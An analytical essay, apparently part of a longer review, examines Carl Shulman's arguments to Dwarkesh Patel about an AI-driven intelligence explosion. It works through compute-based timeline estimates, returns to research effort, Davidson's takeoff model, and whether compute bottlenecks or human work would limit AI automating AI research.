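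The human brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and a child's brain uses a larger share. For most of history, energy spent on thinking was unavailable for fighting infection or surviving a famine. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy limit that keeps other apes from having more neurons. Shulman mentioned hunting and fire, which makes food easier to digest.

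Patel then asked why humans had not become even smarter. Shulman replied that brain size and cognitive ability are only modestly correlated among people, at 0.25 to 0.3, and that brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent. He treated a doubling of brain size as eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 would raise ability by two standard deviations. The larger brain would use about 40 percent of the energy the body now needs. He also noted that harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them fastest from the traits that most affect survival. If malaria killed more people than slow thinking did, selection would mostly act on resistance to malaria.

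The calculation with standard deviations goes far beyond any measured brain, so it can only be illustrative. Herculano-Houzel also cites a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general ability within families, and warns against applying patterns found across species to individuals. A weaker correlation would help explain why human brains stopped growing, but it would also suggest that adding tissue to an existing design may achieve very little.

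Some animals have large brains but few ways to use them. Whales, for example, have no hands. Capuchin monkeys have hands and use rocks to smash open clams, but Shulman said that nonhuman primates do not actively teach such tricks and easily lose them. A few animals copy the discoverer, and the skill disappears when they die or stop practising. Evolution has no foresight, so a species does not evolve bigger brains now just because language would be useful in a million years.

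Human groups can lose skills as well. Shulman recalled a paper, which he believed was by the economist Michael Kremer, comparing regions that had been cut off from each other. Technology advanced faster where more people were in contact. People on the small, isolated island of Tasmania lost some of their fishing techniques. Our ancestors eventually began to gain skills faster than they lost them. These skills supported larger populations, and having more to learn made a larger brain more worthwhile.

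A neural network doesn't face predators or famine, and its developers can give it the written record of human culture. Patel concluded that whatever kept other animals from becoming more intelligent would not hold back AI. That seems right about the drawbacks of large brains, but the role of culture complicates the conclusion. If people owe a lot of their ability to knowledge built up over thousands of years, a network could learn much of that knowledge and still be poor at adding to it, which research requires.

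### Learning from little data

A large language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, yet in 2023 people still did many things better. Shulman agreed that brains learn more efficiently than artificial networks, but he considered animals severely under-trained because their lives are too short. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, a network as large as a human brain should have many millions of years of education. Developers can make up for a less efficient learning method by supplying vastly more experience.

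This reply applies the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind derived from language models, to the brain, which learns differently. It also assumes that the extra experience exists. Shulman told Patel that AI companies were running out of useful text on the internet, and he expected AI systems to generate much of their own practice material. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already done this in Go, starting without any human games and playing against itself so that it always had an opponent of equal skill. In programming, an AI could write problems and tests, and a computer could run the solutions against those tests.

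Go and programming are favourable cases because a machine can check the result. It is much harder to check automatically whether a new theory is interesting or a line of research is worth two years of work. The efficiency of brains is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI will learn every human job than to doubt that it will become very good at writing and testing software, where Shulman expected the acceleration to begin.

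### From difficulty to dates

The comparison with brains suggests that more compute will help, but not when advanced AI will arrive. To estimate a date, Shulman asked Patel to consider how much compute the first advanced AI might need. The low end of the range is the computation a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, which is about what early AI researchers had to work with. It would have been astonishing if that were enough. The high end is the compute needed to rerun evolution with the obvious waste removed. Someone who has no idea where in this range the requirement falls can spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude, giving 10^25 operations the same weight as 10^30 or 10^35.

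Each time the largest training runs grow by another factor of ten in compute without producing advanced AI, that range is ruled out and the higher ones become more likely. If ten equally likely factors of ten remain, each has a 10 percent chance of being the one in which advanced AI arrives. The chance of it arriving in a given year then depends on how quickly researchers increase the compute used in training.

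AI compute had recently been growing much faster. Shulman cited Epoch data showing that the compute used in AI projects had increased by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that increase took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took only 13 years, which he said was about four times the earlier pace. He estimated that in the following ten years or so, compute would grow through about half of the remaining orders of magnitude that human-level AI might require. Someone who began by spreading their belief evenly across that range should then put about half of it on human-level AI arriving in that period, assuming people ever build it.

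This depends heavily on the top of the range. If the largest training runs used 10^25 operations in 2023 and grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, their compute will increase by about seven orders of magnitude in ten years. If better algorithms are also counted, Shulman's figures imply that effective compute grows 16-fold a year, or about 12 orders of magnitude over the same period.

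| Most that AI could need | Orders of magnitude left | Share crossed in ten years, compute only | Share crossed, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 operations | 10 | 70% | 100% |
| 10^39 operations | 14 | 50% | 86% |
| 10^45 operations | 20 | 35% | 60% |

The last column is valid only if the range estimates what AI would require with 2023 methods. Anyone who already allowed for better algorithms when choosing the range would be counting them twice.

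If only compute counts, Shulman's estimated probability of one half corresponds to 10^39 operations. That is close to the low end of what Shulman and Bostrom calculated for evolution, about 3 × 10^38 operations. Their high end is about 3 × 10^51, which a saving of six or seven orders of magnitude would reduce to roughly 10^45, but their uncertainty about the savings is much wider than that. The same method, with correct arithmetic, can therefore support a probability of a third or one close to certainty.

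The possibility that evolution was lucky should lower all these numbers. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that AI needs more compute than the supposed maximum has only 80 percent to distribute across the table, so a 50 percent estimate falls to 40 percent. Researchers could also pass the required amount of compute and still not have human-level AI because they lack an essential idea.

The method best explains why Shulman concentrated his forecast in one decade. If compute had kept growing at its pre-2010 pace, ten years would have covered only about two of the 14 orders of magnitude in the middle row, or 16 percent. The expansion makes human-level AI unusually likely to arrive in those ten years. If the expansion ended after five years, it would cover a quarter of the 14 orders of magnitude, and much of his probability would move to later years.

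Shulman also adjusted the even spread based on the progress he saw. In 2005, he would have lowered the chance of AI in the next five or ten years because nothing looked close to it, but in 2023 he raised it because language models were improving so quickly. Patel supposed that a $100 billion training run might produce something near human level, or at least able to help significantly with AI research. Shulman replied that this might be on the early side but he would not rule it out.

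Shulman's ten-year forecast was for AI capable enough to start an intelligence explosion, not for AI that matches people at everything. He said a system without any weaknesses would be "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion". Someone forecasting when AI will equal humans in every respect can therefore give a later date than Shulman without disagreeing with him about the next few years.

By the autumn of 2026, about a third of the ten years had passed, and the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year, or a little over two orders of magnitude in total. If no system had met Shulman's standard by then, the middle row of the table would give a 40 percent chance for the rest of the ten years, down from 50 percent at the start. The change is small for more than three years of evidence because the even spread doesn't account for what AI systems can do. A more informative measure, suggested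 by Shulman's standard, is how much faster AI research goes when AI does part of the work.

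## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

Shulman's case for a speed-up begins with computer chips, because economists had decades of data on both chip progress and the research effort behind it. He took his numbers from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which argues that in many fields, from chips to crop yields, steady progress takes more and more research.

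### Chips became harder to improve

Shulman told Patel that over the period of the study, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a millionfold, while the investment and labour behind it rose 18-fold. In doublings, that is

log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 and log₂(18) = 4.17.

Chip performance doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of research effort, so each doubling of performance took about 16 percent more effort than the one before. Shulman thought the ratio had fallen somewhat as chips approached physical limits, but less than people might expect, because research effort had also been growing more slowly.

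Bloom and colleagues counted the transistors on a processor rather than measuring computing per dollar. The count doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 21 to 22 times in all, which gives a ratio a little above 5. The choice of measure matters little here, because computing per dollar also doubled roughly every two years, at the rate Shulman and Bostrom had used in 2012.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the relevant research spending of 41 chip companies and equipment makers, then dividing the total by the pay of college graduates. The 18-fold increase is therefore in the number of graduates this money could have hired. The companies spent some of it on equipment and materials, which AI that replaced only the people would not supply.

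The figure of 18 also depends on what counts as chip research. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to exclude research on other products, effort rose only 8-fold. One of their broader measures showed a 26-fold rise. For Intel alone the rise was 347-fold, but Intel was a young company in 1971, with just 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. These three increases give ratios of about 7, 4.6 and 2.5, respectively. Bloom and colleagues still put the increase at more than 18-fold in the peer-reviewed version of 2020.

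This record is discouraging when the researchers are human. A workforce of the 1971 size would have improved the chips of 2014 by about 2 percent a year instead of 35 percent, so one doubling would have taken 36 years. The industry kept its pace by hiring more engineers, but better chips do not create more engineers.

### When the product is also the labour

If AI can do the engineers' work, better chips that double the available computing also double the number of AI workers. The next improvement needs only 16 percent more work, so it takes 58 percent as long as the last one (1.16/2). On Shulman's figures, a millionfold increase in computing would supply a million times as many workers for a job that needed 18 times as many.

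The same reasoning applies to software. A standard model from growth economics is

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

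For growth to stay steady, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. In the time it takes research labour to double, software efficiency then doubles λ/β times. This ratio is the returns to research effort,

r = λ/β.

When yearly research input grows at a steady rate, total input to date doubles as often as yearly input does, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total input.

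Now suppose AI does all the research, and twice the software efficiency means twice the labour. L is then proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant exponential rate. If r is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

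Improvements become harder to find in all three cases, but progress still accelerates if each doubling needs 60 percent more effort and supplies 100 percent more labour.

### Shulman's figures for software

Shulman suggested that each doubling of software efficiency might need 25 to 35 percent more effort than the one before. With λ at 1, a 25 percent increase gives β = log₂(1.25) = 0.32 and returns r of about 3.1, while a 35 percent increase gives β = log₂(1.35) = 0.43 and r of about 2.3.

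Suppose AI takes over all the research when software efficiency is doubling every eight months. After one doubling there is twice as much labour, so the next takes

8 × 1.25/2 = 5 months, or 8 × 1.35/2 = 5.4 months.

Repeating the calculation gives this series:

| Doubling | 25% more effort each time | 35% more effort each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Second | 5.0 | 5.4 |
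| Third | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| All later doublings together | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Total | 21.3 | 24.6 |

The equation implies infinitely many doublings in about two years, which is physically impossible. But the first ten, a thousandfold improvement, would take 21 to 24 months, compared with 80 months at a constant pace. How much of this could happen depends on how far software can improve.

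Shulman expected the doublings to continue until researchers could find no further improvements for the hardware they had. He did not assume that this limit was far beyond the human brain's efficiency. But he thought the AI would still be "wildly super intelligent" because of advantages that people lack, such as vastly more training, the ability to copy itself, and greater speed.

The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research, that r stays fixed, and that the extra AI workers never run short of computing power for experiments. Researchers have since tried to estimate r directly and disagreed about how much a shortage of computing power would slow progress.

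The value of λ also affects the speed. Bloom and colleagues used 1 as their benchmark and checked their results with 0.75. If λ is 0.75 and r is unchanged, Shulman's second doubling takes 5.6 to 6 months, and the whole series takes 27 to 31 months. Progress still accelerates, because acceleration depends only on whether r is above 1.

Shulman had less evidence on software than on chips. He cited *Are models getting harder to find?*, in which Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators applied the same method to machine learning. Growth in papers, citations and employment suggested that the number of people working on software advances took several years to double, while efficiency doubled in less than a year. If "several" means three and efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 4.5. His 25 to 35 percent is therefore more cautious than this comparison alone would suggest. That seems sensible, because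 the comparison attributes all the progress to researchers, including any that came from having more chips for experiments.

### Whether more AI workers would help

Patel doubted that many identical AIs would resemble a large research community. A million people working on a problem may include hundreds of geniuses, but a million copies of one system all have the same ability, and if that ability falls short of genius, the number of copies may matter less.

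Shulman answered with cases where more effort brought rapid progress, including the Human Genome Project and the falling price of solar panels. These cases are good evidence against a sudden limit on the value of extra researchers, but they involved people of varying ability, so they don't settle the worry about copies. He also asked Patel to imagine AIs that could do the work of individual researchers 100 times as fast. If the human research community could solve a problem in a century, a comparable community of these AIs could solve it in a year. That answers the objection only if the AIs match the best researchers as well as the average ones.

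Shulman thought that counting copies gives a lower bound on the benefit. A company can use extra computing to train a larger model, and one larger model is often more useful than many calls to a smaller one. He expected the largest models to act as researchers and managers and to give easy tasks to models perhaps a hundredth of their size.

Shulman thought the closest precedent for this process was human history. Farming and industry supported more people, who made further discoveries, and a growing share of them worked on invention. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, gives estimates of how long the world economy took to double. The doubling that ended around 1500 took 539 years, the one that ended in 1870 took 83, and the one that ended in 1977 took 15. The next two took 23 and 19 years.

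Economic history is evidence both for and against a lasting acceleration, because growth accelerated for centuries and then stopped accelerating. One likely reason it stopped is that people in richer countries began having fewer children, so more output no longer meant more researchers. An AI company could keep turning its gains into more AI labour, but other limits might still stop the acceleration.

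### Why software would improve first

AI could also help design chips. Nvidia had 10,000 or more designers. Shulman thought that if AI did the work of a million, the company would quickly find most of the improvements possible with TSMC's existing manufacturing processes.

A new chip design takes months to reach the first customers and doesn't improve chips already in use, while a better algorithm can run on all of them almost immediately. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and buys 20,000 more. An algorithm that doubles efficiency gives it the equivalent of 240,000 of the original chips. If the algorithm stays the same but the new chips are twice as good, it has the equivalent of 140,000.

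Shulman therefore expected software to improve first, followed by chips and other physical equipment. AI companies would use their systems where the returns were highest, which at first would be research on better software. As those gains ran out, they would shift more of the AI labour to new chip factories, energy and robots, where a lot of building remains even after a good design is finished.

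Patel asked whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion if chips stopped improving. Shulman first said that computing could still become cheaper. A factory normally earns most of its profit in the few years before its chips become outdated. If designs stopped changing, it could make the same leading chip for much longer, spreading the research cost over many more units. Suppliers who now make exotic parts in small numbers could mass-produce them. He thought this might cut costs by another factor of ten, after which electricity would become the main expense.

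Later in the interview, Shulman said that software improvements could go very far if the training runs were large enough. So if chips stopped improving entirely, that would remove one source of acceleration but would not by itself prevent the intelligence explosion.

### Starting before AI reaches human level

The series of doublings assumes full automation, but Shulman thought the acceleration would begin earlier. He looked for the point at which AI contributes about as much to research as people do, adding 50 to 100 percent to their productivity. By comparison, a fax machine might make office workers 0.1 percent more productive, which would barely help its manufacturer invent a better one.

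If AI doubles the output of 10,000 researchers, they make as much progress as 20,000 would without it. With λ at 1, that cuts an eight-month doubling time to four months. A 50 percent boost would cut it to a little over five. Shulman suggested that the next generation of AI might add 200 percent to researchers' output, which would cut the doubling time to less than three months if the work had not become harder in the meantime.

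AI could contribute this much while remaining worse than people at many tasks. A company might replace one worker by running a weaker model thousands of times. It could have the model generate many answers and choose the most common, or use the model to search through many possible moves, as AlphaGo did. Researchers at leading labs told Shulman in 2023 that AI helped them little in their own specialities. It did help them write code in unfamiliar areas, which left them more time for the work it could not do.

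Patel objected that those remaining parts might limit how fast research could go. He thought a few people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, produced most of the important ideas. If AI did half of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go twice as fast. If people still had to do 80 percent of the work, it would go at most 1.25 times as fast.

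Shulman said there was "a lot of truth" in this. He replied that a company may do far more of a task once it becomes very cheap. For example, OpenAI would never employ people to write a billion programming exercises, but it could have AI write them, and they might then account for a larger share of progress. This answer depends on how good the exercises are and whether the skills they teach carry over to research.

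He also acknowledged that partial automation can be nearly worthless. A self-driving car with ten times as many accidents as a human driver could cost more in insurance than it saved in wages. When Patel suggested that unreliable AI might never get the process started, Shulman replied, "this is why we're not there yet". He expected that to change because the computing used to train AI was growing rapidly. That growth is a reason to expect better AI, but it doesn't establish how reliable AI must be before it can speed up its own development.

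### How large the AI workforce could become

Shulman estimated that when AI reached human level, the research workforce could grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. In 2023, the low tens of thousands of people were designing AI chips at Nvidia, and thousands or tens of thousands were working on AI methods. Factories were producing tens of millions of advanced graphics chips a year. He supposed that each chip could run an AI as capable as the best human professionals, which would work around the clock and do the work of 40 or more current employees. Ten million chips would then do the work of 400 million people.

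The estimate supports his point that such AI would come long after the explosion had begun, but it is much less useful for predicting the speed of research at that stage. A workforce 10,000 times as large would reduce an eight-month doubling time to about 35 minutes if λ is 1, or two and a half days if λ is 0.5. Both times are shorter than many training runs, which last for weeks.

Shulman's own forecast was much slower. He expected the doubling time to fall from eight months to perhaps four, then two, and to be approaching one month by the time AI reached a broadly human level. By forecasting months, he implicitly allowed for large obstacles, but he did not calculate how much each would slow the process.

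### Davidson's model of partial automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to estimate what would happen while people and AI shared the work. He announced a draft in January 2023, five months before the interview. He credited Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas, and Shulman told Patel that the report grew out of his own earlier work and that he advised on it. Davidson's model is therefore a more detailed version of Shulman's view and only weak independent support for it.

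Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate them all. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt to it within a year and there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. On this definition, the starting point is AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

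Davidson's model starts with the compute needed to train such systems. In his main scenario, training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and training AI that can do 20 percent of those tasks takes 10^32. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, although Davidson considered anything from one to eight plausible. Better software, better chips and larger budgets all help to cross it.

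For chips, he estimated that each doubling of total research spending produces about five doublings of performance per dollar, close to Shulman's ratio. For software, he estimated only 1.25 doublings. At that rate, the software loop would still accelerate, but each doubling would need about 74 percent more effort than the last. The series that began with an eight-month doubling would then take about 62 months in total, instead of the 21 to 25 months based on Shulman's figures.

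Davidson was also cautious about how fast software was already improving. Most measurements suggested a doubling every one or two years, but he assumed two and a half years, following an earlier study of AI timelines. He said a less conservative choice would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

The model handles partial automation by dividing research into many tasks. When AI takes over half of them, people can concentrate on the other half and double their output per task. If AI then produces far more of its half than people did, total output rises further, but the human tasks still limit it. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). The maximum is 1/(1−x)³ under Davidson's best guess about how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

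| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These formulas help make Shulman's threshold more precise. To double researchers' output, AI would have to automate about 21 to 50 percent of their tasks. The low figure requires almost unlimited AI work on the automated tasks and assumes that people can easily move to the rest. Davidson described his evidence on the strength of these bottlenecks as only weakly relevant, so the range is based on his assumptions rather than on measurements of real laboratories.

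A rough calculation that assumes no help from AI gives about eight years to cross the gap. Accounting for other obstacles to human research lengthens this to 12 years, and including AI's help shortens it to about five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. In the median result, AI takes 2.9 years to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks. In a tenth of the simulations it takes less than 0.8 years, and in another tenth it takes more than 12.5.

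Much of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median simulation results, software efficiency is doubling every 2.4 years five years before full automation. One year before, it is doubling every 0.2 years (about ten weeks), which is similar to Shulman's forecast for that stage.

Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, far later than Shulman's ten-year window. Assuming that AI would typically need 10^31 operations instead of roughly 10^36 moved the median to late 2033, with a transition of only 1.7 years. If 20 percent automation requires much less computing than full automation, AI starts helping with research earlier. Full automation then comes sooner, but people spend more years with powerful, incomplete AI before it arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compared this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, since a continuous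 slope can still be frighteningly fast. Readers can try other inputs in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson expected that once AI could do all cognitive tasks, it would become far better than people at them in less than a year. He thought the available AIs could increase the labour devoted to software research more than tenfold, so that the next doubling would take a month or less. He thought software progress would then be more likely than not to keep accelerating by itself.

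The model leaves out the time companies need to put AI to use or move workers to new tasks, as well as the data and practice environments needed for training. Davidson therefore expected a typical transition to take about 30 percent longer than in the simulations, and gave a 10 percent chance that it would last more than 20 years. But he also thought an abrupt jump in ability could make it very short, and gave a 10 percent chance that it would last less than four months. His software equation does include the need for computing power to run experiments, which can hold back progress even when AI does all the thinking.

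## Whether computing power or human work limits the speed-up

Even a lab that automated all of its thinking would need chips to test the results, and if it automated only part, it would also have to wait for people to do the rest. Patel pressed Shulman on both limits for almost half an hour in part 1. Economists have since estimated the size of these limits, and AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does.

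### Exceptional researchers and unfinished automation

Patel suspected that contributions to AI research jump once ability reaches some level, instead of rising gradually with it. A person or program below the level of someone like Ilya Sutskever might add very little. He pointed out that OpenAI or the trading firm Jane Street could hire many average people to take routine work off their best staff, but they don't. He guessed that people like Sutskever spend most of their time managing others and coming up with ideas, and that a coding tool such as Copilot helps with neither.

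Shulman agreed that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee, and that a good manager multiplies the output of everyone below. But machine learning is also an experimental field that needs a lot of engineering, such as building large clusters of chips and splitting one model across many of them, and the engineers are busy. He expected AI to have an advantage in new areas too, because nobody can have long experience with a tool invented last year, but many copies of an AI can practise with it at the same time.

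Shulman conceded that the stronger the bottlenecks are, the more the gains are "end-loaded" towards full AGI, meaning AI that can do everything people can. If the remaining human work is a strict limit, automating 90 percent of research makes it 10 times as fast and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast, so most of the gain comes from the last few percent. In that case, AI would start helping much later than he expected, and until then progress would have to come from growth in spending. There would also be less warning of the speed-up, because labs would see modest gains for years and then a very abrupt one.

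Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an objection close to Patel's. Standard growth models measure research labour as a single quantity, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips across more tasks, so the AI workforce does not grow.

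Nobody outside the labs has a record of which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. From 2023 to 2025 it doubled about every 131 days. Based on how long METR's 96 tasks take people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. If people still did half of all research, they would do 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two. Tadepalli attributes slightly less than half of the trend to software and still finds capability growing more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, although the uncertainty range runs from 0.6 to 8.2 times.

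This answers Patel only if the hard parts of research are also the parts that take the longest. A researcher may need only an afternoon to find a brilliant idea that colleagues have missed for years, and a time horizon would count that as a short task. METR's tasks must also have a clear measure of success. The estimate is therefore better evidence about engineering work than about the rare talent that Patel was worried about.

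### Experiments need chips

Patel also doubted that research ideas could be tested as easily as code. A programmer learns within seconds whether a program runs, but a researcher may need a $10 million trial run to learn whether a new kind of model is better. Shulman accepted that such experiments would be expensive, but he expected labs to rely more on small networks and small maths and programming problems, and to see whether the abilities they built there would generalise.

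How much this matters depends on how easily a lab can make up for scarce chips with more thinking. Researchers might design each experiment more carefully, or choose better ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in a production function such as

research output = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on experimental compute. Compute and labour are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and poor substitutes when it is below 1. If they are poor substitutes and compute stays fixed, the gains from extra labour have a limit.

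Take a lab with one unit of compute, one unit of labour and equal weights, so that its output is also 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

research output = 1 / (0.5/compute + 0.5/labour).

With ten times the labour, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. A hundred times the labour brings it to 1.98. It can never exceed 2, because even if the second term fell to zero, the lab would still have only one unit of compute. Other elasticities give very different results:

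| Labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 16 | none | none |

A ceiling eventually ends the acceleration, however good the AI researchers are. Suppose AI labour is practically unlimited, software efficiency had been doubling every eight months, and each doubling needs 25 percent more effort than the last (the lower of Shulman's two figures). With σ at 0.5, the first doubling takes four months, the next five, and the fifth almost ten. The first eight take 79 months in total, compared with 64 at the old pace. With σ at 0.8, the first doubling takes two weeks and the first eight take ten months, a 256-fold improvement. So even if labour is a poor substitute for compute, software can improve very quickly for a while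 before compute runs short.

Epoch AI raised this objection in a post that Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Epoch knew of no good estimate of the elasticity in AI research, but thought that other industries, where the inputs are often poor substitutes for each other, offered relevant evidence. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on economy-wide evidence about capital and labour. With equal weights, that range would put the ceiling at two to four times the original output.

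Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. When researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, the companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. An elasticity of 2.6 would mean there is no ceiling on the speed-up.

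They then changed one assumption, because useful experiments may have to grow as the best models do. If so, the number of nearly full-size experiments a lab can run may matter more than its raw compute. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.1. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

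Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent one third as much on it as on training. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over the years would distort both estimates. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio also keeps the number of full-size experiments in the data constant.

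Shulman told Patel that DeepMind once spent more on salaries than on compute for experiments, and that spending had since shifted heavily towards compute. Compute became much cheaper over those years, so its share of budgets should have fallen if labs could hardly substitute it for researchers. The rise in its share favours the first estimate, unless labs bought the extra compute because bigger models required bigger experiments. Budgets alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Shulman's reply about small networks helps his case most if AI becomes better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI is only as good as people at this, the ceiling in Whitfill and Wu's second model stays the same.

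A shortage of chips may also slow progress by limiting the size of the final training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that better training algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. In an extreme case, a new algorithm would bring no gain until its owners had a bigger cluster. But the pattern could also arise because labs were buying more chips every year, which gave their researchers good reason to look for methods that worked at large scale. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for and find methods that worked at that scale instead.

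The time a training run takes could also limit the speed-up. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) list it with scarce compute as one of two major obstacles, since each new generation could take months to train. They expect both to slow progress but see plausible ways around them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to go once round the loop quickly shrinks towards zero. If no doubling in Shulman's series could take less than two months, the series would settle at six doublings a year, which is a 64-fold improvement every year. A minimum training time would therefore rule out the mathematical explosion, but progress could still be very fast.

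### Estimates of the returns to research

Even without a compute limit, the loop accelerates only if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research input, is above 1. Researchers usually estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Tadepalli's calculation is a typical one. Staff numbers at leading labs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the efficiency of AI software about 2.5-fold. Taking logarithms,

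r = ln(2.5)/ln(2.4) = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

The growth rate of efficiency is hard to estimate. Tadepalli's preferred source estimates how quickly models have come to need less computation to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. This estimate is based on the prices of openly available models, with the effect of better hardware removed. On its own, it would give an r of about 1.4, but it covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training. The plausible range for efficiency growth is then about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year.

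Other estimates come from neighbouring fields or different data. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, where good records of program strength exist. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relied on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at both image recognition and language models. Tadepalli lists the results:

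| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several software fields | none given | 1–4 |

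Shulman's figures in the interview imply an r of 2.3 to 3.1, which is higher than any central estimate in the table but within several of the ranges. The comparison he cited from Besiroglu suggested an even higher r, but it attributed all progress to the growing number of researchers.

This is a serious problem for most such estimates, because labs were buying more chips for experiments while they hired. To show how much it could matter, Ho and Whitfill assume that research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold, and they give compute two thirds of the weight. Total input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r slightly below 1. If AI multiplied only the labour, with chips fixed, only labour's one-third share of the input would grow, and the effective return would fall to about 0.3. This calculation takes σ to be 1, the middle case in the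 earlier table, where labour has no strict ceiling. At that elasticity and weight, the loop would need an r above 3, and only the very top of Shulman's range is that high. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the question, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out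 any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which many sceptics consider the largest obstacle to an explosion.

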